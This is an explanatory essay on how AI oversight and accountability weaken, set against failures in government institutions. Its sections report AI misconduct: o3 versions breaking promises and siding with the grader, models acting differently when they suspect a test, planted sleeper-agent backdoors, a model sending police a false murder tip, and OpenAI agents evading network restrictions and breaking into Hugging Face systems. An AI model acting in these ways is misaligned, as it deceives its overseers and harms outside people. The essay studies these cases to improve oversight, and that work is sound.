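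Mowshowitz also regrets a change to the Spec's list of risks. The old list separated misaligned goals from errors in carrying out a task, while the new one groups both as failures that originate with the model. The distinction helps trace a failure to its cause. Clearer wording may be enough for an agent that disables alerts because it misreads an instruction, but an agent that disables them to avoid scrutiny needs different training.

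None of this establishes that OpenAI's rules are becoming more confusing. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and he welcomes the section on oversight. General values may also cover cases like the Slack alerts, which nobody writing a list of rules would have foreseen. But they will make it harder for outsiders to say when a model has broken the rules. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. After a failure, outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the Spec was unclear or the training hadn't worked.

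### Models that side with the grader

There is better evidence of weakened feedback. In reinforcement learning, the main feedback is the grader's score, and a high score can mislead developers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows their intentions and one that aims only for a high score will produce the same work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. "Believes" is shorthand here, since they measure whether changing the belief changes what the model does.

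To change the model's beliefs, the researchers trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies write code in whichever style they think the grader likes, they are siding with the grader against the leadership. If the documents had covered only the grader's preference, the result would have been ambiguous, because a model might reasonably conclude that everyone else wanted the same style.

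The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They then applied the method to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model, making 36 copies at each stage and giving them 14 coding tests. Later stages favoured the grader more. When the documents instead set users, the leadership and an invented European law against one another, the results changed little during training, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to any document they read.

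In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

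The late model had already been breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader valued honesty. Developers who reliably reward honesty may therefore get more of it. But the model's honesty depends on its belief about the grader, so developers can't count on it where no grader is present or the grader is easy to fool. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, produced the same pattern.

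These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. OpenAI had given these versions of o3 no safety training, so they are not the model its customers used. The rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The method took a lot of adjustment, so a weak result on another model might only reflect a poor set of documents.

Two models trained by another organisation, Redwood Research, provide some independent support. Their training had led them to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in one of them, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

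### When a model suspects a test

Evaluations have a related weakness. If a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. When the UK institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

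A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting differently, so Anthropic also looked for an effect on its choices. Reviewers with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated audits. In 43 per cent of those for Mythos 5.2, they found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, if a model misbehaved in, say, 2 per cent of audits, readers can't tell whether to expect more or less misbehaviour in real use.

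In one study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, all six models tested respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar real programming work, although most people would guess that models behave better when they suspect a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the difference ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

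A likely explanation is that the models often misidentified the test's purpose. When a model identified it as a test of respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it treated the genuine warning as a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real work, so the test could still help OpenAI compare models even though it gave the wrong failure rate.

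Evaluation awareness can also leave experts unable to agree on whether a correction has worked. In 2026 the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. A fall in appeals against a welfare office is ambiguous in the same way.

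Monitoring real use avoids part of this difficulty, but it depends on how much a monitor can learn from an agent's actions and reasoning. In May 2026 the institute published a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how such monitoring might become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) followed in December with results from the institute's own tests of new models. Many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor had weakened since May, some faster than the institute had expected.

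This is closer to a direct measurement of erosion than most of the evidence about governments, because the same organisation tracked the same properties over time. However, the organisation had predicted the decline, which could have influenced what it looked for, and seven months is a short period. A property can also weaken without monitors missing more harmful behaviour, if other safeguards compensate.

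### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a police site about unsolved killings. The model filled in a form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

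Detection took the longest of the four steps of correction. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police had the tip in their records, but the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The spam filter kept the police from wasting time on the tip, but it also kept anyone there from seeing it and wondering where it had come from. Because no outsider could raise what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, detection depended on the company's own patrols.

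Once Anthropic had found the tip, tracing it to a particular model and test was apparently straightforward, but the underlying cause is less clear. According to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything that could have destructive consequences. They did not expressly prohibit submitting forms, which looks like a gap in the rules, though a careful reader might have decided that a false murder tip could be destructive.

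The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the incidents in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. That label doesn't obviously fit the false tip in Philadelphia, because the published account doesn't mention any restriction blocking the model. A model that had learned to stop at every restriction might therefore still have sent the tip.

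The company ended the automated test and added a validation step to future ones. It also briefed the White House, began changing its training, and switched off internet access for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. The police still called the delay "unacceptable". White House officials told Axios that notifying the government and fixing such problems were "not optional" (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

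Anthropic corrected this failure much faster than Michigan or Australia corrected theirs, and the harm was far smaller. But the delay suggests that its monitoring had gaps, and there had been an earlier sign of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed another set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case from January.

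Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other cases as serious. Anthropic ran this wider search because an outside organisation's involvement had exposed a gap in the first one. The wider search was an improvement, but it still relied on a Claude model to judge what Claude models had done.

### Why habits spread in training

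Entrenchment in an AI model begins with habits that training reinforces by accident. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δ*z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here Δ*z* is the change in the share of answers with a trait, Cov(*w*, *z*) measures how much the trait and reward vary together, and *w̄* is the average reward.

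Suppose a grader rewards only correct answers. Half of a model's answers sound confident, and these are right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for hesitant ones. The covariance between confidence and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so one round of a simplified training process raises the confident share by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 88 per cent after five rounds and 98 per cent after ten. The model then sounds confident in nearly all its answers, including the wrong ones, even though the grader never rewarded confidence.

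The paper's experiments began with a small artificial system in which each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward. The researchers added a trait that had no effect on the reward but tended to occur with high or low quality. As the equation predicts, the trait spread when it occurred with high quality and declined when it occurred with low quality. They also tested the equation on small language models. The largest commercial models may follow the equation less closely, because companies change the tasks and graders during training.

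On 3 December 2026, Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a broader mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

For example, suppose a company has enough computing power for 1,000 rounds of training. If it uses them all on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind is reinforced 1,000 times. If it divides them evenly among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced ten times, while a habit that works on all of them is still reinforced 1,000 times.

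This is awkward for developers, because adding variety to training tasks is also the standard way to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson. For instance, a model that has learned to please the person asking should lose reward on tasks where that person is mistaken. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new tasks too. However, trying to understand what people want is also useful in almost every task, so the prediction that variety favours general strategies over narrow ones doesn't by itself determine which general strategy a model will learn.

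### Does later training remove a bad habit?

Experiments have produced mixed results. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to behave badly when a particular cue appeared, then gave them standard safety training. The bad behaviour often survived, and one kind of training made some models better at recognising when to hide it. The researchers had planted this behaviour, so it may have been harder to remove than behaviour that arises by accident.

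Schoen and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert misbehaviour, such as secretly withholding information. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, Højmark and colleagues note that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model fitting its behaviour to what it expected graders to reward.

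Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is more pessimistic. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a series of lectures in November, he said that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and that developers can't yet count on any of the available fixes. He said only that this happens sometimes, and a fix that usually works is still worth having if developers can find the cases where it hasn't.

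Catching a habit early probably helps. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. In the o3 experiment, the early version's honesty depended much less on its beliefs about the grader than the late version's did. The researchers didn't try an early repair, so the experiment doesn't prove that one would have lasted.

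### METR agrees with Anthropic, with reservations

Anthropic has claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined that claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

METR reached that conclusion mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

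A judgement that rests on limited capability has to be made again whenever capability grows, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the review came out. If the company had shown that its monitoring was reliable, some of that reassurance would have carried over to the next model. METR's doubts mean that Anthropic might not have known if the models had been dangerous in July, though they don't mean that the models were dangerous.

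The review is also a fairly good example of accountability. Anthropic had to explain itself to an outside organisation, which had access to non-public material, disagreed with parts of the explanation and published its judgement. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so the consequences depend on how customers, investors and governments respond. Outside assessors also need access during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors who see only the finished model could not have caught some recent failures, which arose much earlier.

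### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

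All four steps of correction worked here before the model reached the public. Testers detected a problem, traced it to a particular model and took it to people who could stop the release, and those people stopped it despite intense competition. The case is good evidence against the idea that evaluation awareness has made tests useless, because the model failed whether or not it could tell it was being tested.

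There is less evidence about what happened next. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and says it tested whether its GPT-6.2 models bypassed restrictions, misled users or exceeded their permissions. The successor may have passed because OpenAI fixed the fault, or partly because the model was better at working out what the tests were for. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the release decision itself, so outsiders might not have heard if a model had failed and gone on sale anyway.

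The timing made this correction much easier than those in the Robodebt and Horizon scandals. OpenAI gave up some revenue and a planned launch date, but it had no refunds to pay and no customers who had built their work around the model. Withdrawing GPT-6.1 a year after release would have cost far more, and the people making that decision would have had their own earlier approval to defend.

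## Where does the comparison between institutions and technical oversight fail?

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra went through the same four steps as a successful appeal against a welfare office, but that doesn't prove that both kinds of oversight break down for the same reasons. A mechanism that weakens accountability in government can also weaken oversight of AI models only if the conditions it depends on are present in both. The four most important conditions are an overseer, an overseen party that adapts to being checked, a signal between them, and some difficulty in reversing a decision.

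### Which conditions carry over

In AI oversight, a grader scores the model, company staff check the grader, and outsiders such as METR check the company. METR's relation to the company is already a case of institutional oversight, because an AI company is an ordinary organisation whose managers could ignore a memo, as managers at the Dutch tax authority did. Comparing the grader to a tribunal works poorly, because the grader returns a score and can't request another document or investigate why the same odd case keeps coming up.

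An official learns throughout a career, whereas a language model changes mostly in training. After release, the model usually adapts only to what it reads and does within a task. Peterson's trial-and-error search therefore has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning but a much weaker one in a released chatbot.

Institutions and technical oversight learn about problems from different sources. Much of the bad news about a welfare office comes from people who have lost money and want it back. An AI test whose effects stay inside the test environment harms nobody who could complain, so developers learn only what they thought to record.

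Changes to a model are usually easier to undo than changes to a government department, at least before the model's release, because a developer can return to a saved version and lose some weeks of work. Ministers have no equivalent way to restore a department to an earlier state.

All four conditions were present in an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts how AI agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations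 restarting. A welfare office makes the same mistake when it compensates one claimant for a wrong but keeps the practice that caused it.

The comparison between institutions and technical oversight holds fairly well for blocked feedback and the learning of boundaries. It holds less well for confusing rules, because much of the damage they do in a democracy is to voters and claimants who can't tell whom to blame, and a training run has no voters or claimants.

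### Sanctions before the act, repairs after it

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes an agent assigned to fix a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the program finish by loosening its error tolerance or removing the diagnostic that reveals the problem. A scientist tempted to do this knows it could damage her career, so the possible sanction affects her choice beforehand. The agent has no career to damage, and although engineers can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

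This is right about who bears the consequences, but less so about timing. One version of o3 broke fewer promises when it believed the grader valued honesty, so it was responding to a judgement it had not yet received. Training can apparently produce something that works a little like deterrence, even in a model that doesn't bear the consequences.

DeBardeleben doesn't recommend giving models something to lose, because a system that wanted to keep running might resist shutdown or hide its defects. People already behave this way. Post Office managers who had approved prosecutions, for example, had good reason not to look for bugs in Horizon. A model with no stake in its reputation lacks that motive to hide defects, though training may give it others.

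One might reply that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that the law holds the company liable instead. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but points out that liability affects what an agent does only if the company turns it into controls before the agent acts.

### What overseers can do with a model

AI systems can be tested and changed in ways that people in institutions cannot. If a hiring officer rejects a woman's application, nobody can rerun his decision with a man's name on it, but an auditor with access to a hiring program can run that comparison ten thousand times. Researchers can also tempt a model to lie in thousands of invented situations, which would be entrapment if they did it to a civil servant. They can examine the model's internal activity, and its developer can retrain it and replace every copy.

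*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that oversight of AI could improve on oversight of human-staffed agencies, which relies heavily on checking whether officials followed the right procedure. With AI, overseers might be able to check whether a system is pursuing the statute's aims. The argument depends on the system being reliably aligned with those aims, and the paper accepts that people may align it with the wrong ones.

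A rejected applicant can't rerun an employer's software unless someone gives her access, and a rerun is good evidence only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Copies of a model are also likely to make the same mistake, whereas caseworkers make different mistakes, some of which a colleague may notice.

### Who holds rights, and who holds the records

A welfare claimant can report errors, but she is also entitled to a hearing even if it costs more than it saves, and her vote helps give the government its authority. A model under test has no such rights and gives no one authority. *Follow the Norm* (2026) warns that AI systems' increasingly human-like behaviour encourages users to treat them as accountable, although they lack the moral standing of persons. A tenant whose request is refused may feel, after a fluent apology from her landlord's chatbot, that someone has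 taken responsibility for the decision when no one has.

Technical success can leave a political question unresolved. If a company trained a model to follow its instructions perfectly, citizens could still object that they had no say in those instructions.

An AI company is also unusual in how many roles it combines. The same company often trains a model, tests it, keeps the transcripts and earns the revenue if the model passes. By contrast, when Michigan's unemployment agency accused claimants of fraud, judges heard the appeals and an auditor general examined the agency. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, where someone can actually monitor or stop a system, from institutional control, where identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A working off switch provides technical control, but it is of little use if the only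 person allowed to use it lacks independence because they would lose a bonus by doing so.

This differs from a well-designed government, but nothing about AI models makes the difference inevitable. The Post Office investigated subpostmasters, prosecuted them and collected the money.

### Six arrangements compared

A study that Rost published in April 2026 can help separate the effects of bad institutions from those of capable models. It rates and compares six arrangements, including COMPAS and American medical devices. Rost set the selection criteria before rating any of them. Each arrangement had to be in operation in 2026, be well documented, and add variety in level of government, AI capability, design or field. Rost left out China, for example, because a fair assessment required reading regulations in Chinese.

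The ratings cover six requirements from political theory. Legitimacy means that the people bound by decisions could accept the reasons for them, and accountability means meeting Bovens's conditions. Corrigibility means that outsiders can correct or halt a system, and non-domination means that affected people can contest decisions. Subsidiarity means leaving authority at the lowest level that can use it effectively, and resilience means that the arrangement survives the failure of one part.

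| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
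| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The capability gap between the AI and its overseers widens from the top of the table to the bottom, leaving aside nuclear inspection, which is included only as a possible model for AI. In the other five rows, the number of strained or failing ratings is 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6, in that order. Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination suffer most consistently, and suggests that this is because both require people to understand what a system is doing. Corrigibility and resilience seem to depend more on good design, since a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the software.

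The ratings only weakly support this explanation, though it is sensible. Legitimacy and non-domination are both "strained" for COMPAS, a simple statistical model, and no worse for the UK institute that tests the world's most advanced models. Both fail only under the voluntary commitments. Corrigibility tracks capability more closely, since it is adequate or strong in the three less advanced AI cases and strained or failing in the two most advanced. Rost attributes the UK institute's failure to its lack of legal power over companies. That is probably correct, but weak legal powers could also explain much of the rest of the pattern.

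Rost says that six cases cannot separate the two explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration has operated since 1906, while the companies' commitments date from 2023. Without the commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which Rost considers too few to support even a hypothesis. Rost also devised the framework used for the ratings and wants other analysts to repeat them.

The sample includes no highly capable AI system under a mature regulator with legal powers. Events since April partly substitute for one. Rost rated the companies' accountability as failing because they only reported on themselves. METR's October review of Anthropic suggests that institutions can improve even as models become more capable. But METR's doubts about the company's methods suggest that the capability gap also matters, because access to a company doesn't make its tests reliable.

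### When disclosure stops helping

Rost also distinguishes between the reasons overseers can't see what they need to. COMPAS's method is hidden only because it is a trade secret, so a court order could reveal it. Medical regulators can understand each of the more than 1,250 authorised AI devices but struggle to keep up with them all. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but nobody can count a model's abilities that way, because a test can show that an ability is present but can't prove that one is absent.

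Disclosure is least useful when a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test, or when a company designs, runs and interprets its own tests. Rost thinks whether disclosure is enough may depend on whether the overseen party adapts to oversight, rather than on how capable it is. If so, disclosure should be enough to govern a very powerful protein-folding program but not a less capable system that responds strategically to its overseers.

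According to Rost, finding either of these problems in a low-capability case would count against the idea that they come with a wider capability gap. There are close parallels in older institutions, where English hospital managers changed their behaviour to suit the targets and the Post Office insisted on judging its own software. Neither case involved AI, so they don't strictly refute a claim about AI governance, but they suggest that people create both problems whenever they have the motive and control the records. A capability gap may do its damage by removing the usual remedy. An inspector could see ambulances queuing outside a hospital, but an evaluator may have nothing so obvious to look at.

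### When separate checks fail together

A companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), deals with a much wider gap. It compares a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited role in government to a central bank. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but its leaders still have to testify before legislators, who can influence who replaces them. Legislators may be unable to set interest rates well, but with help from economists they can see whether inflation met its target. Each check depends on legislators' ability to judge the bank for themselves. Rost argues that if overseers lost that ability, all the checks would fail together.

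If three checks each miss 30 per cent of serious mistakes and fail independently, 2.7 per cent of those mistakes get past all three. If the checks always miss the same mistakes, 30 per cent get through, even though no single check is worse.

Critics could object that the conclusion is circular, because a ruler nobody can understand will obviously fail under theories that require citizens to understand their rulers. Rost replies that the same framework produces mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the framework can distinguish good arrangements from bad ones, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The paper treats a gap as "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so the failure of those checks is partly built into the definition.

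The point about shared weaknesses still holds, and it applies to current models. If a company's tests, monitoring and outside reviewers all relied on a model's written reasoning, and that reasoning became misleading, the company would lose all three safeguards at once.

### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) go further and try to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, no way of assigning responsibility meets all four of their requirements. Only participants who helped cause an outcome may bear responsibility for it. Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome. At least one participant must have more than a trivial share, and the shares must add up to 100 per cent.

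The theorem applies only where people and AI systems influence each other in a loop. Suppose one AI system drafts benefit decisions and a caseworker edits them. A second system analyzes her edits and adjusts the instructions it gives the first, which changes the drafts she sees next. The pattern of decisions comes from all three adjusting to one another, so none of them can fully predict it.

Each AI system gets an autonomy score, the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how far it acts outside what its supervisors would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of theirs. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of *n* members, the shares can therefore total at most *n*(1 − Λ). That is less than 1, and full assignment is impossible, when

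Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

The value on the right is the Accountability Horizon, which is about 0.67 for the caseworker and two AI systems. If the lower autonomy score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, each member can bear at most 28 per cent of the responsibility. Together the three can bear at most 84 per cent, which leaves at least 16 per cent unassigned.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that transparency and audits cannot solve this applies only at a fixed level of autonomy. Under their definitions, a tool that helped the caseworker understand the AI system's beliefs would reduce the system's autonomy. Lowering 0.8 to 0.7 would reduce the score to 0.63, below the horizon.

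The theorem doesn't apply to pure human review because there is no loop. If AI systems write drafts, officials check every draft before it takes effect, and nothing flows back to the AI during that decision, the officials make the final decision and can see what they are approving. In one of the paper's examples, 20 elected officials and staff review the work of four AI systems this way, and the theorem doesn't apply however autonomous the systems are.

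This exemption may mean little in a busy office. A caseworker who approves 30 drafts in two and a half hours reviews them only formally. Her decisions may also become training data for the next version of the software, which creates a loop over months even if there is none within a single decision. If the software is an agent, she may never see most of its steps. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that findings about chatbots, where a person can review every output, don't transfer to agents that act without review at each step. None of the studies it examined covered agents.

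### Do the assumptions fit real organisations?

The theorem's weakest step is the limit on foresight. Someone who can't predict how an AI system thinks can sometimes still predict the result. If a screening program rejects 95 per cent of applicants, a landlord who knows nothing about the program's reasoning can expect a rejection with 95 per cent confidence. The limit of 1 − Λ therefore doesn't hold in general without a further assumption about which outcomes are hard to foresee.

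The model also leaves out the manager who decided to install the software and could switch it off, and the vendor who built it, though a court would probably ask about them first. It limits responsibility to members of the loop on the grounds that nobody outside can affect the outcome, which treats the manager's and vendor's decisions as fixed.

The law does not always limit responsibility to what a person could foresee. Employers can be liable for their staff's mistakes, and a court can sometimes make any one of several wrongdoers pay for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible for what it jointly caused. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly argues that careful design can keep responsibility with people or legal entities, and that whether anyone can steer and evaluate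 a system is a design decision.

The horizon rises from 0.5 for a loop of two members to 0.9 for a loop of ten, so spreading a decision among more participants makes it easier to assign all the responsibility on paper. Thompson's problem of many hands is nearly the opposite, because a victim gains little from ten people who each bear a small share of the responsibility.

In another respect the theorem is too lenient, because it lets software hold a share of the responsibility. One of its examples is a loop of a physician and two medical AI models, where Λ is 0.175, far below the horizon of 0.67. By the paper's formula, the physician can bear at most 82.5 per cent of the responsibility, so the software must bear at least 17.5 per cent, and a patient's family can't collect compensation for that share from a diagnostic model.

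The autonomy scores in these examples are invented. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's consistency, and nobody has yet measured such scores in a working organisation. The theorem gives a good reason to ask whether an AI system is adapting to its reviewers, but it does not prove that accountability must fail if the system adapts.

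### Does oversight weaken predictably as AI improves?

According to a broader argument, each method of governing AI weakens in a predictable way as the technology becomes more capable. Lawsuits become less effective because an autonomous system's actions are harder to trace to a person's decision. Testing falls behind because the number of things a model might do grows faster than the number of tests. Self-regulation weakens when a company could lose its lead by being cautious. Controls on computer chips should remain effective longer because chips are physical objects, though more efficient software gradually increases what each chip can do.

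Some of this is plausible, but it treats several separate causes as one. Companies can abandon their promises because of competition even if their products are mediocre. Tracing can also become easier, since software often leaves detailed records. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions from the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, whereas it took a royal commission to establish what officials had known about Robodebt. Overseers can also use better AI themselves. The UK institute's finding that agents became harder to monitor during 2026 does fit the argument.

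A proper test would hold the institution constant while the models change. Researchers could plant known faults in successive generations of models and give evaluators the same time and budget to find them, along with the best AI tools available at each date. If evaluators found a smaller share of the faults in each generation, that would support the argument, but a steady share would seriously weaken it, at least as a claim about testing.

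Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long they take to build each system and how long they take to check it. Several years of these figures would show whether checking was falling behind, but only alongside a measure of quality, since a company can always finish sooner by checking less.

Researchers would also need to compare similar models under different institutions, such as a regulator that can block a release and a purely voluntary scheme. Supporters of the argument claim that the decline is predictable, so they should publish their forecasts in advance. They might predict, for instance, that in two years evaluators will miss twice as many planted faults as they do now, while controls on chips will be just as effective.

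## What slows or reverses the erosion?

Experiments like these would take years, but governments and companies can start fixing weaknesses in accountability without waiting for the results. Most of the remedies are older than AI, so there is some evidence about how well they work and how they fail.

### Naming someone who can say no

When many people contribute to a decision, a legislature can require that someone be made responsible for it in advance, so that a victim doesn't have to work out who was. Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have had to sign statements of what they are responsible for. The regulator can fine a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area.

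In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. A sister company had run the project with dozens of subcontractors, so the blame could have been spread among many firms. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. They could fine him without working out which subcontractor had made which mistake.

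That took five years, and such fines are rare. Most of the banks the regulator surveyed in 2020 said the rules had improved behaviour, but they had an incentive to give their regulator favourable answers.

The remedy also fails if the law names the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controls. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, although federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. Under Davies's rule that people are accountable only for what they can change, the person named in a welfare office would be the director who can suspend the software, rather than the caseworker who has five minutes for each draft.

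### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Such assessors look for problems themselves instead of waiting for reports, so they can find ones that no outsider is in a position to report, such as a false murder tip in a spam folder.

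Anthropic admitted six people from METR in October. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms below come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

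| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and usually model architecture | Models, code, data and monitoring records chosen for each project, but not internal Slack messages |
| Scope | The level of risk, incidents and company practices | Separate projects, such as METR's study of misbehaviour in one large training run |
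| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list |
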